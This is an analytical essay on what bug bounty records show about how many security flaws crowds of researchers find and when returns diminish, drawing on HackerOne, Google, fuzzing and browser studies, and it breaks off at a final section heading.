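# Bug bounties as evidence on how much a crowd of searchers finds, and when returns diminish

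## How bug bounties work and what their records show

A bug bounty program is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws in its systems. Most accounts credit the idea to Netscape, the early web browser company, which began its program in 1995. Google opened one in 2010, and Apple and the US Department of Defense now run programs too. The searchers are usually called researchers, hunters or white-hat hackers. Some search full time, while others also work for a company or university. They decide what to look at and for how long, and the organisation normally pays only for valid reports.

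*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's own data, reports that the company paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023. In 2025 Google paid 747 researchers a total of $17.1 million, according to the German technology site heise online. HackerOne, a bounty platform (a company that hosts programs for many organisations), recorded $81 million in payouts and 84,900 valid reports in the year to June 2025, according to its *Hacker-Powered Security Report*.

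Bug bounty programs record a date and usually a payment for each accepted report. This makes their records attractive for studying how much more a crowd finds when more people join, when they search for longer or when the pay goes up. How useful the records are for this depends on how programs decide which reports to accept, and a lot of searching never produces a report.

### One report, from submission to repair

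Whether a company pays for a reported flaw depends first on its bug bounty program's rules. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, by Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, examines the rules of 111 public programs on HackerOne as they stood in January 2016. The rules typically name the sites and apps in scope, exclude others (such as a blog that a third party hosts), and list kinds of flaw that earn nothing. They also often forbid or limit automated scanning. A flaw that lets someone read other customers' invoices could earn a good sum on the company's main site but nothing on a business partner's.

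The researcher writes up the steps that reproduce the flaw and submits them. Either the company's engineers or the platform's staff then triage the report, which means checking, ranking and routing it. If the platform's staff do this, the company reviews their verdict. HackerOne's help page *Report States* lists the possible outcomes. Triagers close a report as "not applicable" if it describes no reproducible problem, as "informative" if it is accurate but calls for no action, and as spam if it has nothing to do with security. They close it as a duplicate if someone has already reported the flaw, if the company already knew of it, or if one fix resolves several reports. A duplicate is therefore often, though not always, a rediscovery by a second outsider.

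If the report passes these checks, someone rates its severity. At the software company GitLab, according to its public handbook page *HackerOne Process*, staff score the report on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, copy it into the company's issue tracker and give it a due date. Scores run from 0 to 10. Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* gives the usual conversion, in which 9.0 and above is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 4.0 to 6.9 is medium. More severe flaws tend to earn more. Among the 3,000 most recent public reports on HackerOne when Walshe and Simpson gathered their data, around the start of 2019, a critical flaw earned $7,924 on average, a high one $2,610, a medium one $786 and a low one $225. But single payments for critical flaws ranged from $200 to $200,000.

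Developers then repair the flaw, the researcher may test the repair, and the company closes the report as resolved. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts payment at the end of this sequence.

Most reports don't lead to a fix or a bounty. In 2015, nearly 600 researchers sent about 1,500 reports to the program HackerOne runs on its own software (HackerOne 2016). The company fixed 58 flaws, roughly one for every 26 reports. It paid bounties for 38 of them, a total of $41,100 shared by 41 people.

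The unit of counting also varies. At Google, most reports produce no entries, but one report can produce several for different product teams, and reviewers merge entries that share an underlying cause. Wang and colleagues counted entries after merging. This differs slightly from counting resolved reports, as on HackerOne, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

### Why the second finder usually gets nothing

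Most programs pay only the first person to report a flaw, because a second report of the same information is worth little to the company. Paying for every report would also invite abuse, since a finder could share the flaw with nine friends and together they could collect ten bounties. But HackerOne paid more than one researcher for a few of its 2015 flaws. The security platform Cantina pays bounties for the first valid report, but its time-limited competitions give everyone who finds the same flaw the same score, as Rao explains in *Does it matter who submitted the finding first*.

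The rule turns the search into a race. On its page about *Duplicates*, Google acknowledges that researchers can lose weeks of work to someone who reported the same flaw days earlier, or in one case seconds earlier. It advises them to report a flaw as soon as they find it, even before they can show that an attacker could use it, and it offers grants that pay researchers even if they find nothing. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes an opposing incentive. If the reward rises over time to make up for growing difficulty, a researcher gains by waiting, up to the point where a rival might report first. The date in a bounty record is therefore when someone chose to report the flaw. They may have found it earlier, and how much earlier depends partly on the competition.

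### Public and private programs

Large technology companies such as Google run their programs themselves. Their engineers judge the reports, and the full data stay inside the company unless it shares them. Smaller organisations more often use a platform, which brings in researchers, handles the payments and, for a fee, does the first round of triage.

A program can also be public, open to anyone with an account, or private, open only to invited researchers. According to its guide *Private vs. Public Programs*, every program on HackerOne begins as private and may stay that way. HackerOne suggests going public only after a company has invited more than 100 researchers and received ten vulnerability reports, and it warns that the volume of reports can then increase five- to tenfold. Bugcrowd told the trade magazine CSO in 2020 that 90% of its programs were invite-only. Researchers in private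 programs agree to secrecy terms and can lose their accounts for merely mentioning that such a program exists.

One reason to keep a program private is to avoid worthless reports, which made up a large share of submissions in the early years. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, by Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, gives the platforms' figures. On Bugcrowd's public programs, companies marked 34.5% of submissions invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. On HackerOne, the share was 54% before the platform changed its rules in 2015. "Invalid" covers spam, reports of flaws that do not exist or do no harm, and reports about systems outside the program's scope.

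Bugcrowd's *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015) reports that 39.5% of submissions to its public programs were duplicates and only 18% were valid. In its invite-only programs, 36.1% were valid. The two platforms' invalid rates are not quite comparable, because HackerOne counted a duplicate of an invalid report as invalid, as it explained in *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* (2015), while Bugcrowd counted all duplicates separately. HackerOne then scored researchers on their past accuracy and capped the number of reports that low scorers could send, and by its own account the invalid share fell to around 25%. These figures are now out of date, because AI tools have driven a surge in reports since February 2026, as Lee (2026) describes in *Navigating the AI Wave*.

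### What the records leave out

For a program on HackerOne, an outsider can look up the launch date, the number of resolved reports, and the minimum and average bounty. For single reports, Walshe and Simpson could collect the researcher's username and the time of submission, and sometimes the severity, a description and the payment. These records cover only the end product of the researchers' work. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) criticize most earlier studies for the same limitation, which arose because those studies took their data from programs.

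The most serious gap in the records is that they don't show how many hours researchers spent searching. If a program receives ten valid reports in January and five in June, the remaining flaws may be twice as hard to find, or researchers may have spent half as much time looking because a newer program caught their interest. These explanations have opposite implications for how many flaws are left, and the monthly counts fit both.

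The records also omit failed searches. Someone who looks for two weeks and finds nothing leaves no record, so dividing the number of flaws by the number of people who reported one overstates how much the typical searcher finds. Sign-up figures are not a good substitute for the number of searchers. By mid-2015 Bugcrowd had 17,994 registered researchers and had paid 566 of them, about 3%. HackerOne advertised more than 600,000 registered researchers in early 2020, but its co-founder Alex Rice told CSO that 9,650 users had submitted valid reports in 2019. CSO's own reporter held two of the 600,000 accounts and had forgotten one of them. The number of people who made a serious attempt presumably lies between the number paid and the number registered, which differ by a factor of about 30 on Bugcrowd's figures.

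Bounty data also miss flaws that people find but sell elsewhere or publish themselves. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags cite an analysis by Frei and colleagues in which commercial vulnerability markets handled between 10% and 15% of the flaws in major vendors' software, and another study that found much higher prices on the black market. Some finders refuse a bounty's terms. Jonathan Leitschuh, who discovered a serious flaw in Zoom's Mac app, turned down a bounty because it came with a non-disclosure agreement, and published his findings when the company missed his 90-day deadline. The bias is probably worst for the most valuable flaws, since they have the best alternative buyers, so a long spell without critical reports is weaker evidence of safety than a long spell without minor ones.

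Private programs also distort the records. If a program runs privately for a year before it opens to the public, the invited researchers may already have found the easy flaws. An analyst who counts from the public launch will then miss the steepest part of the decline in discoveries. The number of researchers invited also depends on what they find. HackerOne sends fewer invitations as a program receives more reports, and pauses them once the program reaches its target number for a 30-day window. A badly built website could reach its target with 30 researchers, while a well-defended one keeps inviting people for months. In a naive comparison of the two, adding researchers would seem to reduce the number of flaws found.

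Public reports also make submissions look better than they are overall. Of the 9,942 public reports that Zheng and colleagues gathered from HackerOne, 1,400 (14%) were invalid. HackerOne reported in *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* that 28% of all incoming reports were invalid after its first round of reforms, even under a narrower definition of invalid. The two figures cover different periods, so the comparison is rough. Zheng and colleagues also compared pairs of near-identical reports that had received different outcomes, and found that reviewers tended to favour the researcher with the higher reputation, so whether a report is marked valid depends partly on who submitted it.

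### Four things "diminishing returns" can mean

When people say a bounty program has reached diminishing returns, they mean that adding more of some input now yields fewer new flaws than it used to. They often don't specify the input, which could be any of at least four things.

Returns can diminish as more researchers join, which can be tested by holding each person's effort fixed and comparing what the hundredth contributes with what the tenth did. They can also diminish as a single researcher spends more time on a target, so that the fortieth hour yields less than the first. In their economic model of bounties, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags assume that the number of flaws a researcher finds always increases with hours worked, but ever more slowly. They support this assumption with earlier experiments and models.

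Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags also describe an experiment in which Edmundson and colleagues asked 30 people to review the code of a small web application containing seven flaws. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group would together find them all about 95% of the time. Different people evidently miss different flaws, so extra hours from one reviewer may yield very little when an extra reviewer would still help a lot.

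Returns to time describe how the number of flaws reported changes as a program ages, for example from its first year to its third. They are hard to interpret because much else changes over the same period, as researchers leave for newer programs and developers ship code with new flaws. Returns to money, finally, are what a program gains by offering larger rewards. Larger rewards work by attracting new researchers or by persuading existing ones to search longer or try harder targets. A program could easily show falling returns to time but good returns to money if its researchers had left and a higher reward would bring them back.

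Two mathematical ideas help to put numbers on such statements. A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed exponent:

flaws found = *a* × (researchers)^*b*

If *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, figures invented for illustration, 100 researchers find 20 flaws, 400 find 40, and 1,600 find 80. Doubling the number of flaws found takes four times as many researchers. The first 100 researchers find one flaw for every five people, while the last 1,200 find one for every 30. An exponent of 1 would mean that flaws found grow in proportion to researchers, and any exponent below 1 means diminishing returns. The curve keeps rising for any positive exponent, however small, so a power law cannot hold forever if the number of flaws is finite.

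Elasticity is the percentage change in flaws reported divided by the percentage change in reward. If the number of flaws reported follows a power law in the reward, the exponent is the elasticity. Wang and colleagues calculate it from the average amount paid per flaw, since the maximum on a published price list may be far from what researchers receive. Suppose a company raises its average payment from $1,000 to $1,500, which is 50%, and the flaws reported each month go from 10 to 12, which is 20%. The elasticity is 20 divided by 50, or 0.4. The monthly bill rises from $10,000 to $18,000, so the two extra flaws cost $4,000 each. That is more than the new price of $1,500 because the company also pays the higher rate for the ten flaws it was already getting.

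## Why the next bug is usually harder to find

Suppose each flaw in a piece of software has a fixed chance of turning up in any week that one researcher spends searching. Call that chance *p_i* for flaw number *i*. A flaw with *p* = 0.05 escapes one week's search with probability 0.95 and escapes *n* weeks in a row with probability 0.95^*n*, so the chance that someone has found it by then is 1 − 0.95^*n*. Adding up the same expression for every flaw gives the expected number of distinct flaws found:

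expected finds after *n* researcher-weeks = sum over *i* of [1 − (1 − *p_i*)^*n*]

Effort is measured in researcher-weeks, so ten researchers searching for one week count the same as one searching for ten. If *p_i* is the chance that one researcher-week finds flaw *i*, then after *n* researcher-weeks the next one finds, on average, the sum of *p_i*(1 − *p_i*)^*n* new flaws. Every term in that sum shrinks as *n* grows. Returns therefore diminish even if all flaws are equally easy to find, because some later searching turns up flaws that someone has already reported. The slowdown is sharper if some flaws are much easier to find than others, because the easy ones are found first and the hard ones remain.

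### Ten easy flaws and a hundred hard ones

Suppose a website has 10 easy flaws, each with *p* = 0.05 per researcher-week, and 100 hard ones, each with *p* = 0.0005. At first, researchers find 0.55 flaws per researcher-week, nearly all of them easy. They have found about 7 flaws after 20 researcher-weeks, about 20 after 200, almost certainly including all 10 easy ones, and about 73 after 2,000.

By week 200 the discovery rate has fallen from 0.55 to 0.045 flaws per week, but about 90 of the 110 flaws remain. A manager might reasonably think the site is nearly clean, because a new flaw now takes about 22 weeks of searching to find instead of two. Between weeks 100 and 200 the rate falls only from 0.051 to 0.045, because searchers have found so few of the hard flaws.

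The shape of the curve depends on how the *p_i* are spread. All three websites in this table start with the same discovery rate:

| Flaws on the site | Found after 20 weeks | After 200 | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with *p* = 0.05 and 100 with *p* = 0.0005 | 7 | 20 | 73 |
| 11 with *p* = 0.05 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| 110 with *p* = 0.005 | 10 | 70 | 110 |

After 20 weeks, nobody could tell the top site from the middle one by counting the flaws found, even though one has about 103 left and the other has four. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* makes the related point that an analyst who doesn't know the true equation of a discovery curve can't justify any particular extrapolation of it.

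*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves that repeating a search is always less effective when some flaws are harder to find than others. If one search misses a randomly chosen flaw with some probability, two such searches both miss it with at least the square of that probability, and exactly the square only if all flaws are equally hard to find. A flaw that one search missed is probably a hard one, so the next search will probably miss it too. In the example, 20 weeks of searching miss a random flaw 93% of the time. If another 20 weeks had the same chance of missing it, independently of the first 20, both would miss it 87% of the time and 40 weeks would find about 14 flaws, rather than the correct figure of 11.

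### Why testing leaves the rare flaws in place

Long before bug bounties, software engineers found that the failure rate of a large system falls slowly with testing, roughly as *k*/*t* after *t* random tests, for some constant *k*. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth therefore takes ten times as much testing. The chance that any single bug survives falls much faster, exponentially with *t*. Adams first measured this slow decline in failure rate in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems.

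In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) try to explain the gap. They assume that testers fix every bug a test exposes, so the rate at which tests fail is also the rate at which bugs disappear. That rate only goes down over time. The number of bugs removed after *t* tests is therefore at least *t* times the current failure rate, and it can't be more than the number the program started with. A program that started with 1,000 bugs and has been through 100,000 tests can fail on at most one test in 100.

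This gives a ceiling on the failure rate. Brady and colleagues also argue that large programs follow a curve of the same shape over a wide range of *t*, because their bugs differ enormously in rarity, and each tenfold band of rarity contains about as many bugs as the next. Testing removes the bugs one band at a time, and each band takes ten times as long as the last. Going from 1,000 tests to 10,000 therefore removes about as many bugs as going from 10,000 to 100,000. This argument is less secure than the ceiling because it depends on how rarity is spread among the bugs. The invented website, with its two clumps of flaws, would not follow the curve, but Adams's data do fit it for the rarer bugs.

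The "Murphy's law" of the title is the result that debugging removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with the tests applied. A bug that the tests hardly ever trigger barely affects their results, so it stays. After long testing, a program can work very well for its testers but still contain most of its rare bugs, which may be triggered when people use it differently.

But how rare a bug is depends on who chooses the tests, because testers concentrate on the features they know and the uses they expect. If a team runs 1,000 tests on one tenth of a program, it removes bugs from that tenth as thoroughly as 10,000 tests spread over the whole program would, and leaves the rest untouched. The team's own failure rate is almost no evidence about the untested parts. Brady and colleagues report that, in their experience of software development, a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns,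 and the next tester often finds several important bugs quite quickly. This is what their theory predicts, but they give no counts, so the evidence is anecdotal. They also suggest that testers work in parallel instead of one after another, since each would then find bugs more often.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* applies the idea to bug bounties. It treats each researcher as a slightly new environment for the software, because each brings a different mix of skills and habits. In its HackerOne data, finds fall off after launch more slowly than 1/*t*, which the study presents as a step towards validating the theory. But bounty records don't directly measure anyone's *p_i*, so they can't show how different the environments are.

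### What a different searcher adds

The model can account for this if *p_i* depends on the searcher as well as the flaw. Suppose everyone still finds the ten easy flaws at the same rate, but there are ten kinds of researcher, and each kind can find only ten of the hundred hard flaws, with *p* = 0.005 per week. Averaged over the ten kinds, every hard flaw still has *p* = 0.0005.

A team of one kind of researcher finds 20 flaws in 2,000 researcher-weeks, the ten easy ones and the ten hard ones its kind can find. After that it has nothing left to find, however long it works. If all ten kinds share the 2,000 weeks equally, they find 73. If the company pays for 200 more weeks after the single-kind team has finished, the same team can expect to find practically nothing new, while a newcomer of another kind can expect to find about six more flaws.

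This is an extreme case because the specialisms do not overlap at all. With partial overlap, the newcomer would find fewer bugs. The mixed crowd does better than a crowd of people who all look in the same places, but no better than a crowd of generalists with the same average *p_i*.

Littlewood and colleagues had data from an experiment that compared two ways of finding faults in railway signalling software. Students learned either to check the code by reading it or to test the running program, and each then examined two programs with eight planted faults each. The results came from 27 checkers and 36 testers. Some faults were easy for one group and very hard for the other. One fault was missed by 15% of checkers and 94% of testers, and another by 78% of checkers and 28% of testers.

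Littlewood and colleagues used these miss rates to calculate what share of the faults a pair of people would miss. On the program where the two groups differed most, two checkers would miss 25.3%, two testers 32.9%, and a checker and a tester 17.9%. On the other program the figures were 23.5%, 28.2% and 19.9%, in the same order. Replacing one of two checkers with a tester therefore helped, even though testers did worse on average. Sixteen planted faults are a small sample, and the experimenters assigned the methods, whereas bounty researchers choose their own and could easily all choose the fashionable one.

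### What duplicates reveal about the flaws still unseen

In practice nobody knows the *p_i*, so nobody can calculate the curve in advance. But a searcher who keeps count of repeat sightings can estimate its slope using Good-Turing estimation, a method Good credited to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. The number of flaws seen exactly once, divided by the total number of sightings, including repeats, approximates the chance that the next sighting will be of a new flaw.

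The number of flaws seen exactly once, divided by the researcher-weeks of effort, estimates the current discovery rate. In *n* researcher-weeks, flaw *i* turns up exactly once with probability *n* × *p_i*(1 − *p_i*)^(*n* − 1). Summing this over all flaws and dividing by *n* gives the sum of *p_i*(1 − *p_i*)^(*n* − 1), which is the expected number of new flaws in week *n*. Dividing the number of flaws seen once by total sightings instead of weeks estimates the share of sightings that are new.

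If nobody repaired anything on the invented website, researchers would come across flaws about 110 times in 200 researcher-weeks. About 100 of these sightings would be of the ten easy flaws. About nine flaws would turn up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next sighting is of a new flaw is 9 divided by 110, or 8%, which matches the true value. The next sighting would therefore have a 92% chance of being a duplicate, even though 82% of the flaws would still be unknown. A high duplicate rate means the remaining flaws are rarely seen, but there can still be many of them.

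Estimating how many flaws are left is harder. A common formula, Chao1, squares the number of flaws seen once and divides by twice the number seen exactly twice. On the website, the expected number seen twice is less than one half, so an analyst would usually see none or one. The formula gives no answer if there are none, and if there is one it estimates about 40 remaining flaws when there are actually 90.

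Applying this to a bug bounty program needs care. If a company fixes a flaw within days, nobody can find it again, so even a common flaw may be recorded only once. The same can happen when researchers don't report a flaw because they suspect someone else already has. The records also omit failed searches and hours worked, so they can at best be used to estimate the chance that the next report is new, not how long it will take to arrive.

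### Software testing as a search for species

The records are much better for fuzzing, which means automatically running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs to see whether any makes it misbehave. A fuzzer logs every attempt, including those that find nothing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) points out that this puts software testers in the same position as ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest. Ecologists identify each insect's species, know that their sample misses many rare species, and have developed statistics over decades to estimate what they missed. In this analogy, each test input is an insect, and its species can be the path it takes through the program's code, the error it causes, or any other property the tester can detect.

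Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the image-processing library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would find a new path, or one new path per 142,000 inputs. At AFL's speed, that meant one every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. No input had crashed the program, so the same estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would expose a new error.

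The time since the last discovery, which AFL already displayed, was a poor guide by comparison. It was about 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, even though new paths had become ten times rarer by then. A bounty manager therefore has reason not to read much into one quiet month or one lucky week.

Estimates of the total number of paths were less reliable. Böhme used Chao1 to estimate that AFL had found 77.6% of the paths after 12 hours and about 98% after 24, which implies totals of roughly 6,370 and 5,200. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408.

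All these figures cover only what the fuzzer can generate. If it never produces a file above a certain size, the figures leave out any flaw that needs a larger one. They also assume that the *p_i* stay roughly constant. AFL breaks this condition to some extent, because it keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them, so forecasts can be too low. Ten minutes into the run Böhme describes, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Human researchers also build on their discoveries, so forecasts of what they will find can probably be too low as well.

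### The exponential cost of new finds

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, estimated how much a tester would gain by running the same fuzzer on many more machines, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of computing time. They ran two fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, mostly for six hours per program, and repeated each run between four and 20 times. They simulated the extra machines by dividing the time of every discovery by the number of machines, so a flaw found after 64 minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on 64.

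Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new finds. Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical example. If Google moved from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million and found five new critical bugs in a month, an attacker would need about 250 million machines to find the next five in the same time. Adding machines helps much more with finding the same bugs faster. With 512 machines, the fuzzer would need less than a minute to find what one machine had found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

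They explain the pattern with the discovery formula. As machines are added, the chance of finding any single flaw stays near zero, then rises fairly suddenly and levels off near one. If the flaws differ widely in rarity, these rises are evenly spaced on a doubling scale and add up to a straight line. Brady and colleagues inferred essentially this spread of difficulty from Adams's data. The rule fails if all flaws are equally rare or only one is left. It also fails for the invented website, where going from 20 to 200 weeks adds 12 flaws and going from 200 to 2,000 adds 54.

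Fuzzing experiments provide independent evidence that some real bugs turn up far more often than others. Zhao and Liu (2016), in *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing*, collected 363 distinct bugs from 60,000 fuzzing runs on Linux programs. A small number of bugs caused a large share of the crashes, while most caused only a few. Zhao and Liu then used these measurements to simulate a software company and an attacker searching for bugs with identical methods. Even when the company did 30 times as many runs, the attacker still found, by luck alone, an average of two bugs in the video tool ffmpeg that the company had missed.

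The evidence that the required effort grows exponentially is stronger for code coverage than for security flaws. Böhme and Falk mostly measured how much of a program the fuzzer exercised. They counted vulnerabilities directly in 25 programs, each with at least one known flaw. Some results were worse than the exponential rule predicts. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

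Human search differs from this set-up in two ways, with opposite effects. The machines are copies of one another, so adding a machine is the same as adding time. A new researcher may have quite different *p_i*, which would make the rule too pessimistic about adding people. But the simulation also assumes that every machine instantly receives any useful input another has found, whereas bounty researchers compete and have good reason to keep half-finished leads to themselves. When Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers that did not share inputs, the group covered little more code than 32 simpler fuzzers that made no use of their own results.

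Machines also keep searching at the same pace when finds become rare, while people leave for other bounty programs. People learn from one another in a way that identical fuzzers can't. If someone publishes a new technique, the *p_i* of every flaw it can reach may rise suddenly for everyone who reads about it.

Better methods have the same effect in fuzzing. Practitioners commenting on the results told Böhme and Falk that a fuzzer with a better way of generating inputs can cut the resources needed for a given find by orders of magnitude. Böhme and Falk concluded that testers who stop finding flaws should improve the fuzzer instead of buying more machines. AISLE, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that each new capability also exposes a new set of rare flaws, which is why fuzzing never exhausted the flaws in the encryption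 library OpenSSL.

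## What more researchers add

Extra copies of the same fuzzer soon bring steeply diminishing returns. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, the study of HackerOne by Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, found no such slowdown among people. It covers 35 public programs up to February 2016, and compares the number of bounties each program had paid with the number of researchers who had taken part. The best-fitting power law was:

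flaws found = *a* × (researchers)^1.10

The exponent of 1.10 has a standard error of 0.03, so the range within two standard errors is 1.04 to 1.16, all above 1. Programs with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many finds, or about 7% more per researcher. Programs with ten times as many researchers had about 12.6 times as many finds. Taken at face value, these figures show increasing returns to researchers.

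### How much one person finds

In the same data, the chance that a researcher earns more than *x* bounties in a single program falls roughly as 1/*x*^1.63. Of every 100 researchers who earn more than five bounties in a program, about 32 earn more than ten and about 10 earn more than 20. The distribution is skewed, but not extremely so. If the exponent were 1 or less, the distribution would have no finite average, and one researcher could easily account for most of a program's finds.

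Maillart and colleagues conclude that each researcher can expect to find only a bounded number of bugs in a given program. In their data, a researcher's 2*k*-th find in a program is about 28% as frequent as the *k*-th, while total earnings by that point are about 2.6 times as large. The expected payoff therefore falls by about a quarter, and the researcher does better to try another program. They attribute the limit to each person's particular skills and mindset. But people also stop finding bugs in a program because they leave it, so the limit may partly reflect where they chose to stop.

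The size of the limit is also unclear. The 2016 version of the study puts it at about 400 bounties, while the 2017 preprint gives about 40 in the text and 400 in a caption. If the power law held exactly from the first bounty up, about one researcher in 400 would earn more than 40 bounties in a program, and about one in 17,000 would earn more than 400. HackerOne had thanked only about 4,500 people across all its programs by September 2017, so a maximum of 400 would not be evidence of a limit.

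The lower figure is more plausible. *On Bounties and Boffins*, an essay by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, reports that in another set of HackerOne data, covering 61 programs over 23 months, the six most prolific people earned 161 bounties between them.

### Whether a bigger crowd causes more finds

A company can't use the exponent of 1.10 to predict what would happen if it recruited more people. One problem is that the data consist of rewards, so only people who earned at least one count as researchers.

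Suppose 100 people search a website, and ten of them earn 15 bounties between them. On a similar site, 1,000 people search, and 20 of them earn 30 bounties between them. Ten times as many searchers found twice as many flaws, which is an exponent of 0.3. But an analyst who sees only the people who earned bounties will report that twice as many researchers found twice as many flaws, which is an exponent of 1. Leaving out the 1,070 people who found nothing hides the diminishing returns. Because everyone counted has at least one find, such data are unlikely to show an exponent far below 1.

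The study also compares different programs rather than following one program as its crowd grows. Large and popular systems probably contain more flaws, and they also attract more researchers. Older programs have had longer to accumulate both. In the study's separate regression on 1,212 monthly counts of reports, busier websites received significantly more reports. But the fit that produced the 1.10 doesn't adjust for traffic, size or age.

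Suppose three sites with 100, 200 and 400 flaws attract 50, 100 and 200 researchers, who find 20, 40 and 80 flaws. Finds are proportional to researchers across the sites, so the fitted exponent is 1. But if the smallest site doubled its crowd to 100, its finds might rise only from 20 to 24, because the extra people would be searching for the same 100 flaws.

An exponent above 1 is a hint that the programs differ in more than the number of researchers. If people search a fixed piece of software independently, doubling the crowd can at most double the number of bugs found. Researchers could exceed this limit by helping one another, for example by publishing techniques that others then use.

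Chance could also push the exponent slightly above 1. A program with 20 researchers probably has none of the rare people who find dozens of flaws, while a program with 500 probably has several. A typical large program will then have more finds per person, even if researchers learn nothing from each other.

The sample is also small, at 35 programs. It leaves out another 45 public HackerOne programs that didn't publish detailed rewards, and an unknown number of private ones. The standard error of 0.03 reflects only the scatter of the 35 programs around the line, so it doesn't account for any of the problems above.

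The exponent shows that successful researchers in crowded programs earned about as many bounties each, on average, as those in quiet ones. We would expect a lower average in the crowded programs if they had nearly run out of flaws. This is some evidence against severe crowding, but the amount each additional searcher finds could still fall a lot.

HackerOne is less cautious. In a post about the "breadth and depth" of its crowd, it tells customers that more hackers make them more secure, citing a 2015 study by Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, which found that programs with more hackers had also fixed more flaws, with a very strong linear correlation between the two. The same objections apply to this correlation. A platform could get much better evidence by inviting different numbers of researchers, chosen at random, to similar private programs, but none of these studies does this.

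### A few prolific researchers and a long tail

The Trail of Bits essay reviews *Fixing a Hole*, in which Ellis, Huang and colleagues studied the 61 HackerOne programs and 45 months of Facebook's program. The 7% of participants with ten or more finds earned 1,622 bounties, or 39% of the total, while the other 93% earned 2,523. The top 1% in each data set, 13 people in all, earned 435 bounties, just over 10% of the total.

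A power law with an exponent of 1.63 would also give the top 7% close to 40% of the bounties, but it would give the top 1% nearly 20%. The comparison is loose, because one study counts finds per program and the other across programs. Still, the most prolific people found less than the power law implies, which fits the idea that something limits them.

Payouts can be more concentrated among a few researchers than finds are. The ten highest earners on Bugcrowd had collected 23% of all payouts by 2016, according to CIO Insight's *Super Bug Hunters Collect Millions in Bounties*. Trail of Bits notes that prolific researchers also tend to report the most critical flaws, which pay the most.

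People draw opposite lessons from this pattern. Trail of Bits concludes that an elite few do the real work. According to Laszka and colleagues, Zhao, Grossklags and Liu found that the long tail of less productive researchers also makes significant and diverse contributions as a group. I don't think shares of bounties alone can settle the disagreement. If a prolific researcher reports a flaw on Monday that someone else would have reported on Thursday, the company gains three days, but the researcher gets credit for the whole find. Fast researchers will collect many such flaws, so their share of bounties probably overstates how much a program would lose without them.

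HackerOne most values researchers who return to the same program. Its average program had 16 participating hackers a month, six of whom had taken part before, while the top programs had 56, with 19 returning. Returning hackers produced the great majority of resolved reports, and the average bounty rose with each successive find a hacker made in a program. HackerOne takes this as a reason to cultivate loyalty. But hackers who reach a tenth find are not typical of those who submit a first, so the average could rise even if no individual improved.

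The 2017 preprint of *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* also distinguishes two ways that researchers specialise. Some learn one company's product thoroughly, which leaves them fewer programs to move to, while others master one type of flaw and look for it everywhere. The top 1% on HackerOne submitted to an average of nearly five programs each. Trail of Bits suspects that many of them are security professionals with a side job, who set up scanners and alerts for the few types of flaw they know best.

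Newcomers may bring specialities that a crowd lacks. Peters (2015) writes in *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* that researchers at Penn State found that as a community of web researchers grew, it reported more flaws and a wider variety of them. The Penn State researchers recommended attracting newcomers as well as rewarding veterans.

### Staff and outsiders find different flaws

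Web browser developers publish security reports from their own staff alongside those from outsiders, so we can see more directly who finds what. Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, studied 21,169 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Outsiders submitted 9,537 of them, Google's staff 4,127 and Google's automated tools 7,505.

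Memory buffer errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, made up 43% of the staff's reports of flaws in released versions of the browser and 22% of outsiders' reports. Outsiders reported relatively more flaws in the user interface. Staff can see unreleased code earlier and may concentrate on it, but this can't fully explain the differences, since they persisted when Sivagnanam and colleagues looked only at released versions.

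Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to Firefox in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. Outsiders there most often reported flaws in the code that handles the structure of web pages, while staff most often reported flaws in the JavaScript compiler. In both browsers, the flaws reported by the two groups differed significantly in type, severity and the components affected.

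These differences suggest that outsiders complement the staff, but they don't measure how much, because two groups could report different mixes of flaws and still find many of the same ones. A crowd that finds varied flaws also doesn't necessarily look where attackers do. The Firefox component that attackers exploited most often was relatively rare in outsiders' reports, though Atefi and colleagues could identify only 18 exploited Firefox flaws.

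### How often two people find the same flaw

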